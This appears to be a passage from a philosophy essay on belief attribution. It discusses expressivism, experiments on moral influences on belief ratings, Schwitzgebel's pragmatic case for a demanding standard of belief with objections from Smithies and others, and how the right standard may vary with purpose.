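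The two-part model can avoid the simplest version of the problem. If the speaker accepts a standard of sincerity throughout, the words can mean in both premises that Sam meets that standard, and the argument is then valid. But a listener who accepts a standard of coherent behaviour will mean something else by the same words, so when she says "No, he doesn't", she is denying something the speaker didn't say. Their factual beliefs are compatible, as they would be if contextualism were true, and only their endorsements conflict.

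*Folk psychology without metaphysics* (2023) acknowledges that problems with two-part models have led many philosophers to reject expressivism about attitude reports, but argues that it can still be defended with other tools. One candidate is inferential expressivism, which explains a word by the inferences we draw between the attitudes we use it to express. The book *Reasoning with Attitude* develops this approach and, according to the University of Connecticut's description, solves the Frege–Geach problem. Applying the approach to "believes" would still require saying which attitude a belief report expresses and what follows from it.

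### Beliefs as excuses

Expressivists have another argument, based on what people do with belief reports. Fernández Castro (2017), in *The expressive function of folk psychology*, starts by observing that we can often predict what people will do without thinking about their beliefs. When a waiter walks towards our table, we expect him to take our order because that is what waiters do. We tend to mention beliefs when something has gone wrong. Someone who arrives late says, "I thought the film started at six", and someone still in pyjamas says, "I thought it was earlier".

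Fernández Castro cites an experiment by Joanna Korman and Bertram Malle (2016), who asked people to explain either ordinary or puzzling behaviour. Both groups gave about the same number of explanations, but those explaining puzzling behaviour mentioned mental states more often. Fernández Castro concludes that people who attribute beliefs are more like lawyers defending a client or building a case against a defendant than like scientists. To excuse or condemn someone, we have to treat them as responsible for acting on what they took to be true. He thinks that merely describing someone's inner state couldn't do this.

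Plain descriptions often excuse people. "The train broke down" can excuse being late, and "I was in Leeds that night" can answer an accusation of burglary. Neither sentence has an evaluative meaning. They work as excuses because they are true and because the people who hear them already have views about what it is fair to expect. "I thought the film started at six" seems to work in the same way. If the speaker knew that it started at five, she has no excuse, even if her claim would have excused her had it been true.

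Fernández Castro compares explanations that mention beliefs with explanations that don't. We can say that a man refused dessert because he has been gaining weight, or because he thinks he has been gaining weight. On his view, we evaluate the man's reason for refusing in both cases. The second explanation also makes clear that only the man is committed to the claim about his weight, so the speaker can add, "but I'm not sure he has". The two explanations do differ in this way, but a descriptivist can account for the difference just as well, since a report of what someone thinks leaves open whether he is right.

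The argument also concerns a different kind of evaluation. If Fernández Castro is right, someone who says "He thought the building was empty" assesses the man by holding him to a commitment. Expressivists who rely on Sam's case think the speaker endorses a standard for deciding which of the man's dispositions count. A speaker could do one without the other, since Sam's two observers might hold him equally responsible for promoting the paintings and still disagree about what he believes.

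### Do moral opinions influence belief attributions?

If we often mention beliefs when we are blaming people, blame may affect which beliefs we attribute. Psychologists and philosophers have tested this with stories in which someone causes a side effect without caring about it. In the original story, by Joshua Knobe (2003), a chairman hears that a profitable programme will also either harm or help the environment, depending on the version. He says he doesn't care either way and adopts the programme. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent of participants said he had harmed it intentionally, but when the programme helped, only 23 per cent said he had helped intentionally.

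Kneer (2017), in *Perspective and Epistemic State Ascriptions*, asked about belief. In his version, Mr Smith runs a company that sells film posters, and his assistant tells him that a cheaper printing technique will harm the environment or, in a second story, help it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Smith *believed* the technique would have this effect. The average rating was 6.0 for harm and 3.9 for help, although the assistant was equally clear in both stories.

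Other participants imagined being the chairman. To help them do this, Kneer first had them make two business decisions, about whether to hire ten more people and whether to buy a factory in Australia. They then said whether they themselves had believed that the technique would have the effect. He also ran both versions with a story about a corporate reorganisation that would increase or decrease sales in New Jersey. The average ratings were:

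| Story and point of view | Bad side effect | Good side effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, judging Smith | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Environment, imagining being the chairman | 5.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Sales, judging Smith | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Sales, imagining being the chairman | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The last difference was small enough to be due to chance. The first story had 254 participants and the second had 115, so the results for sales are less precise.

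Blame doesn't explain this pattern very well. In the environment story, 84 per cent of participants blamed the chairman for the harm, but only 38 per cent blamed him for the fall in sales. Yet among participants who judged Smith from outside, the difference in belief ratings was slightly larger for sales than for the environment. And people who imagined being the chairman assigned blame about as often as people who judged him from outside, but the side effect made much less difference to their answers about belief.

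Mark Alfano and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't involve blame. People have good reason to stop and think when they are about to violate a norm, so we expect them to form beliefs about what they are doing. They have less reason to think about a harmless bonus. On this explanation, participants infer that Smith gave more thought to the harm than he would have given to the benefit. The inference could be wrong, but it would be an ordinary factual one. Kneer points out that the theory doesn't easily explain why imagining being the chairman matters, since Alfano and colleagues think we form our own beliefs in the same selective way.

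Research on the "true self" suggests that people's values have a more direct influence. Participants read about someone who has changed, for example from a neglectful parent into a caring one or the reverse, and say whether the new behaviour reflects who the person is deep down. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe found in 2014 that people were more likely to see the true self in changes for the better. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of their studies with 803 Americans and found the same pattern.

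They measured effect size with partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for after other known sources of variation are removed. The effect of whether a change was morally good or bad was about 0.2, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the original study. Liberals and conservatives also tended to see the true self in changes that fitted their own politics, and this effect was much larger than in the original study (0.35 compared with 0.04).

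These participants were judging people's selves, not their beliefs, but we often talk about belief in similar terms. At sixty, Daniel says he didn't believe in equal respect "deep down" when he was thirty. A stranger who shares Daniel's politics might be more inclined to think his egalitarian speeches come from the real Daniel and his condescension is only a habit. If so, she would be choosing which of his dispositions count toward what he believes partly because she approves of some of them.

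It wouldn't follow that approval is part of what "believes" means. A teacher may give higher marks in arithmetic to pupils with neat handwriting, but "correct" doesn't mean "neat", and she would change the marks if she noticed this. Researchers could test whether belief attributions are similar by showing the same participants both versions of a story and asking whether their answers should differ. If participants said Smith's beliefs were the same in both cases and corrected their ratings, the effect would look like a bias. If they stood by the difference and gave a moral reason for it, that would be better evidence for an evaluative meaning.

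Expressivism could be true even if moral opinions had no such influence. Someone can endorse a standard of sincerity because she thinks we should listen to what people say about themselves, and she can apply it equally to polluters and philanthropists.

The friend who has been reading about small slights gives a moral reason for his standard. He pays more attention to Louise's jokes because he now knows how much harm such jokes can do. That harm is a good reason to ask her to stop, which both friends already want. But the jokes would do the same harm if she told them out of habit, so he still has to explain why the harm is also a reason to say that she believes foreigners are mean.

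## Which standard we should adopt

Louise's friend could argue that we ought to use "believes" in a way that makes harmful jokes count, because of the good this would do. He would then no longer be trying to show that such jokes reveal what she believes. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2021), Schwitzgebel gives practical and moral reasons of this kind for a demanding standard. He sets aside his earlier argument that treating people like Juliet as in-between cases makes better psychological sense.

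### Where the facts leave a choice

Schwitzgebel's method applies only to what he calls antecedently open cases, where more than one classification fits the facts well enough. Suppose a woman enjoys her work, is close to her family and would change nothing about her life, but rarely feels cheerful. Is she happy? We could say yes, no or partly without being wrong about any detail of her life. Each answer emphasizes some features of her life over others, so he thinks we should ask which features we want the word "happy" to pick out.

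We have no such choice when all the facts support the same answer. For example, Daniel believes his car is where he parked it this morning, even if saying otherwise might do some good.

A representationalist may reply that we have no choice about equal respect either, because Daniel has stored a certain representation or he hasn't. Schwitzgebel gives a practical answer in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. Suppose two of your friends find plaid dungarees hideous. Both would refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them and think less of anyone who bought a pair, but different mental machinery produces these reactions in each friend. You would still want a word for what they have in common, if only because it matters when you buy clothes for either of them. Schwitzgebel thinks this is the word we would use most, and that it might as well be "belief".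 This is a good reason to have such a word, though psychologists may want another one for the machinery. But it doesn't settle what we should say about Daniel, whose reactions conflict.

### A word for what matters most

Daniel sincerely says that the working poor deserve equal respect, but he doesn't live that way. Still, his dispositions don't divide neatly between what he says and what he does. He sometimes listens to a poor person's story with real admiration, and some of his passing thoughts go against his opinions. On a plane, he might see a man who looks like a migrant labourer stretched out in an exit row and a man who looks like an engineer squashed into a middle seat, and briefly feel that something is wrong.

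Schwitzgebel argues that we shouldn't call Daniel a full believer. In outline:

1. "Belief" is one of the most important terms in philosophy.
2. Without an exceptional reason to do otherwise, we should use so important a term for the most important thing it could plausibly name.
3. "Belief" could plausibly name either what people endorse on reflection or how they act, react and think in general.
4. How people act, react and think in general is more important.

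Therefore, we should use "belief" for the general pattern.

He recommends the word "judgment" for what people endorse on reflection, so Daniel judges that the working poor deserve equal respect but only partly believes it. To show that "belief" is the more important term, he counted philosophy abstracts from 2000 to 2016. Forms of "belief" and "believe" appeared in 13,480 of them, and forms of "judge" and "judgment" in 6,497.

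In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Smithies points out a problem with separating judgment from belief in this way. Philosophers have cared about belief partly because they connect it with sincere assertion, knowledge and responding rationally to evidence. If Juliet can sincerely assert that the races are equally intelligent, know it, and respond rationally to the research, all without fully believing it, then much of what made belief important now belongs to judgment. Schwitzgebel could answer that belief keeps its most important role, connecting what people think with how they live. But we can't tell which phenomenon is most important until we know what we want the concept of belief for.

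Schwitzgebel treats the argument as setting a default and adds three supporting reasons. He thinks the argument could still hold without one or perhaps two of them.

### Credit for saying the right thing

Schwitzgebel's first supporting reason is that a demanding standard better expresses our values. If we say that Daniel believes in equal respect, we imply that the sincere endorsement he shares with ordinary believers matters more than what he lacks. Schwitzgebel doesn't want to let Daniel or himself off so lightly. "It's easy to talk," he writes. "It's hard to change your life." The same standard gives more credit to someone like Huckleberry Finn, who thinks he ought to turn in a runaway slave but can't bring himself to do it.

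Wang Yangming, a Chinese philosopher of the early sixteenth century, was stricter than Schwitzgebel. He held that a son who neglects his parents doesn't know how he should treat them, and he refused to give people half credit for knowing what is right and struggling to do it. Schwitzgebel would give them half or quarter credit, especially if they feel guilty when they fall short.

Smithies denies that attributing a belief gives anyone credit. He thinks believing something is feeling convinced of it, or being disposed to. When we say that Juliet believes in racial equality, we say which standards of rationality apply to her. Her belief ought to guide her grading, and it doesn't, so we can criticise her for failing to live by it. Smithies thinks we can't make this criticism if there is no fact about whether she has the belief, so it is Schwitzgebel's view that excuses her.

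He adds the reverse case of Julian, who is convinced that his own race is superior but never treats anyone differently because of it. Schwitzgebel's account places both Julian and Juliet in between believing and not believing, even though Juliet has responded well to the evidence about race and Julian has responded badly.

Schwitzgebel can make this distinction by saying that Juliet's judgment is reasonable and Julian's is not, and that Juliet ought to live by hers. Smithies replies that if judgments have to meet all the same standards as beliefs, they are beliefs. At this point they agree about what is wrong with Juliet and differ mainly over whether to call her judgment a belief. The word still matters if people who hear that Juliet believes in racial equality expect her to grade fairly, because they would then be giving her credit for more than her judgment, whatever Smithies means by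 it. Researchers could find out how often people expect this.

### Keeping philosophy broad

Schwitzgebel's next reason is that although volcanologists can reasonably study only volcanoes, philosophers should look at the whole of how people think and live. Davidson, Fodor and Dennett used "belief" because they wanted to explain thought and action in general. If we now use it for what people would endorse on reflection, we may misread them and narrow the scope of our own work. Schwitzgebel imagines describing the subject to a cousin who is a firefighter, and would be prouder to say that philosophers who study belief care whether people live by what they say.

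Philosophers could attend to conduct without changing how they use "belief", as Gendler did when she introduced "alief". Schwitzgebel has no objection in principle, but he guesses that philosophers will move away from intellectualism faster if he builds on the demanding strand already present in "belief" than if he tells them to look at something else as well. He offers little evidence for this, and the debate that followed Gendler's paper is some evidence against it, since many philosophers responded to her new word by writing about habits and reflexes. In any case, this reason carries little weight outside philosophy, because people like Daniel's grandmother aren't trying to change an academic discipline.

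### Flattering ourselves

The last of the three reasons is that a demanding standard makes us less likely to think well of ourselves too easily. Suppose a father says that his children's happiness is far more important than their grades. If endorsement is enough for belief, he can find out in a few seconds whether he believes this by asking himself whether it is true. On Schwitzgebel's standard, he has to ask whether signs that his children are happy please him more than a good school report does.

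This is the most persuasive of the three reasons, because it describes a benefit that anyone might want. But the father benefits only if he examines himself honestly. He could adopt the demanding standard, recall the one weekend when he told his son to forget about revision, and conclude that he passes.

The standard might also make some people more comfortable. Daniel's condescension should trouble him if he thinks he fully believes in equal respect, but he may find it less jarring if he decides he only half believes in it. Schwitzgebel doubts that many people would react like this. He adds that people sometimes act more wisely than their opinions suggest. For example, Nancy says that her underachieving son will soon be one of his company's top salespeople, but her other reactions are more pessimistic. If she regards her belief as mixed, she may feel freer to be cautious, which could be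 good for her. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is more common.

### Objections about how people would react

One objection is that beliefs about respect and happiness are untypical, since nobody has to live up to the belief that snow is white in order to hold it. Schwitzgebel replies that he chose beliefs we care about having, and that the same conflict could arise even in mathematics. Someone might agree that a line segment contains as many points as the whole of space, and then keep drawing conclusions that assume it doesn't. But his reasons apply mostly to beliefs that people are proud of, so they would justify a demanding standard for those beliefs and still allow an easier one for others.

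We could also recognise two kinds of belief, one that requires only endorsement and one that requires more. *Evidence for multiple kinds of belief in theory of mind*, a 2025 paper by Van Leeuwen, Vesga and Lombrozo, suggests that ordinary people may already draw such distinctions. Schwitzgebel objects that "belief" would become ambiguous whenever we used it without an adjective, and that cases like Daniel's don't fit neatly into either kind. The second objection is stronger. Daniel's generous tips are conduct and his reaction on the plane is a thought, so it would be inaccurate to say that he has the kind of belief that shows in thought but lacks the kind that shows in conduct.

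Other objections depend on facts about people. Social movements rely on people declaring what they believe, often before they fully live up to it, and saying "these are my judgments" would not inspire people in the same way. Schwitzgebel is happy for people to keep declaring their beliefs, as long as we then tell them that they have to act accordingly to go on believing what they say. This might make declarations more meaningful, but it might also discourage people who aren't yet sure they can live up to them.

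Several philosophers, including Gendler, have told Schwitzgebel that his approach may be too harsh. If we question whether Daniel believes what he says, he may get angry and stop listening. We might do better to say that of course he believes it, and then point out how badly his behaviour fits that belief.

Psychologists have studied frank confrontation. In experiments by Alexander Czopp, Margo Monteith and Aimee Mark (2006), participants made stereotyped guesses about black people, and someone then confronted them. Participants disliked being confronted, especially in a hostile way, but afterwards gave fewer stereotyped answers whether the confrontation was hostile or mild. Robin Scaife and colleagues gave people feedback about their implicit racial bias and found that excusing them made them no more willing to change than blaming them did. Julia Becker and Manuela Barreto (2014) studied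 how far men and women support aggressive ways of confronting sexism, not whether such confrontations work.

These studies give some reason to doubt that frankness usually backfires. But they compared different tones and messages about bias, not different descriptions of what people believe. To test Schwitzgebel's proposal, researchers could tell some biased teachers "You don't fully believe your students are equal" and others "You believe they are equal, so why do you grade like this?", then compare how the two groups grade the next set of essays.

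Schwitzgebel also points out that Daniel may find it easier to hear that he is in between than that he doesn't believe in equal respect. He thinks this will hurt even less once we notice how many of us are like Daniel. Few people would say that good looks make someone a better student or employee, but a large review by Judith Langlois and colleagues (2000) found that attractive people get better treatment in almost every area of life the researchers examined.

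### Attributions that change people

Telling Daniel what he believes may change him as well as describe him. In *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) argues for what she calls the regulative view, on which we talk about beliefs and desires primarily to form and regulate our minds according to shared norms, and only secondarily to detect what is already there.

She compares this to learning chess. Beginners learn to move and plan in ways that other players recognise, which also enables them to understand what those players are doing. If a beginner's opponent makes a baffling move, she assumes that one of them has made a mistake, rather than trying to work out what other game he might be playing, and they have to settle whose mistake it was. Similarly, children learn what someone with a given belief should say and do, and other people correct them when they fall short.

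Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, gives an example that fits this view. A man tells you he believes a team will lose, and then bets on it to win. You could decide that he doesn't believe it after all, or you could hold him to what he said and demand that he change his bet or explain it. We can't treat a medical guess this way. If you think someone has COVID and the test is negative, you have to withdraw the guess, and telling the patient to be more consistent would be no use.

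There is evidence that people sometimes grow into what others think of them. Peters, in *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading*, illustrates this with Will, a cabinetmaker who wrongly thinks his son Ron wants to be one too. Will buys Ron tools and praises his efforts. Ron enjoys the attention and practises, and eventually he does want to be a cabinetmaker. A review by Lee Jussim (2017) found that such self-fulfilling prophecies do occur, but their effects are often moderate and don't last. Self-fulfilling prophecies can also do harm. If Tom wrongly thinks Jane is angry with him and becomes hostile, he may make her angry.

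This gives us a reason to be generous. Daniel may try to live up to a belief in equal respect if we tell him he has it, but he may stop trying if we tell him he despises waiters. Tumulty calls the first kind of attribution aspirational, and thinks it is appropriate when the person shares the aim and has a good chance of reaching it. Once Juliet has noticed her bias and begun to correct it, a friend might say that she believes in racial equality. Earlier, the same friend might tell her that she thinks white people are more intelligent, hoping to shock her into looking at how she grades. Tumulty regards both remarks as legitimate.

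Tumulty thinks the generous remark may push Juliet to improve, because people want to behave as others expect. This is her reply to the worry that Juliet will hear the remark as praise she has already earned. Tumulty also thinks people will be less defensive, because it is easier to admit that they don't yet fully believe in equality than to admit that they are racist.

Peters accepts that attributing beliefs to people shapes them, but argues that we can't shape them effectively unless we can tell what they already think. Daniel's grandmother needs to know whether he is careless or contemptuous before she can judge which remark would help. Generosity to Daniel can also be unfair to other people. If his family keeps telling him he believes in equal respect, and he takes years to grow into that belief, the busser has to put up with him in the meantime. A remark that helps Daniel when his grandmother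 makes it to him could mislead someone about to work for him.

### Different purposes, different standards

The best standard therefore depends partly on what we want to do with the answer:

| Purpose | What we need to know | What should count most |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting conduct | What the person will do in a certain situation | What they have done in similar situations |
| Relying on testimony | What the person thinks is true after considering the evidence | What they say carefully and sincerely |
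| Assigning blame | What the person understood when they acted | What they had in mind or could easily have recalled |
| Advising a third party | How the person will treat someone in that position | How they have treated others in that position |
| Knowing oneself | Whether one lives by one's opinions | As many settings as possible, especially unguarded ones |

We can often predict what people will do without mentioning belief. *The Folk Psychological Spiral* points out that we can also understand people through their personality traits, habits and social practices. "Daniel talks down to waiters" is more useful to a restaurant manager than any claim about what he believes.

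Testimony is different. If a journalist asks Juliet what research shows about race and intelligence, her answer is worth having because she has studied the subject. Her unfair grading doesn't give the journalist any reason to think she has misreported the research.

A demanding standard for belief could lead us to excuse people we should blame. Suppose a man knows that a gun is loaded, and would say so if asked, but waves it about at a party and shoots someone. If we decided that he didn't fully believe it was loaded because he didn't behave as if it was, his carelessness would excuse him. We blame him more than someone who thought the gun was empty, because he had the information and ignored it.

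Advice to a third party can be much blunter. When the younger student asks whether Juliet thinks the white students are smarter, the older one can simply say yes. Tumulty thinks this is acceptable because they both know the younger student is really asking how comfortable the class will be for students like them. The same answer could mislead a dean who wanted to know whether Juliet argues for racist views in public.

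Schwitzgebel's standard works best for self-knowledge, and he doesn't insist on it everywhere. When readers questioned his summary of the paper, Schwitzgebel (2021) agreed in *Against Intellectualism about Belief* that in a seminar we could simply say that Daniel believes in equal respect, because only what he will defend matters there. This brings Schwitzgebel close to the view that different standards suit different purposes. He thinks we should choose between them on practical grounds, and takes everyday claims like the father's as the central case.

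### Choosing settings to suit ourselves

If the right standard depends on the purpose, people can pick whichever purpose gives them the answer they want. For example, a politician campaigns for state schools but sends her daughter to a private one, and an opponent says she doesn't really believe in state education. When a colleague in his own party campaigns for clean air but drives an old diesel car, he says the colleague believes in clean air but can't afford to replace the car. He judges her by her private conduct and his colleague by his public statements. He may not notice that he has switched standards, since people tend to see someone's true self in the changes that fit their own politics.

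Some of Tumulty's remarks about tricky cases suggest ways to limit this, such as looking for other attitudes that would explain the conduct before we question the belief. For example, the politician may think that state schools are generally excellent, but that her daughter needs to get away from a particular group of bullies.

We can also ask whether the belief should stay the same from one setting to another. Tumulty's example is the belief that milk from shops is usually safe to drink. If someone seemed to believe this in some settings and not in others, we would wonder whether she had understood it. This test can help the critic if the politician says that state schools are good enough for everyone's children, because the politician's own daughter is then a fair case to raise.

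Another check is whether the audience will form false expectations. Voters who hear that the politician doesn't believe in state education may expect her to cut school budgets. If she has spent fifteen years voting to increase them, the opponent has misled those voters, even if he could defend his remark as a comment on her private life.

The opponent could also decide which settings count before he thinks about whom he is judging, and then apply the same rule to his colleague. He might still judge the two differently, since the colleague may be unable to afford another car, but he would have to check. And he should give the politician a chance to answer. In McGeer's comparison with chess, a player who can't make sense of a move has to allow that the mistake may be her own. Zawidzki likewise treats attributions as moves that other people can contest.

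Schwitzgebel shows similar caution about religious people who, like Ruth, don't seem to live by their doctrines. He suggests that they may believe in a forgiving God. Or they may be weak-willed, in which case we should find that they feel guilty or make serious plans to avoid temptation. Their dispositions may also change during the week. A man called Antonio might have all the dispositions that belief in God requires while he is in church on Sunday, and lapse into something like atheism on Monday. We could then truly say on Sunday that he believes, although over the whole week he would be in between believing and not believing. None of these possibilities gives us a reason to attribute the belief to someone who only ever says the words.

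If the opponent and the politician still disagree after all this, he can drop the word "believes" and say that she campaigns for state schools and pays for a private one. Voters would have the facts and could apply their own standards, though they might choose those standards just as selectively.
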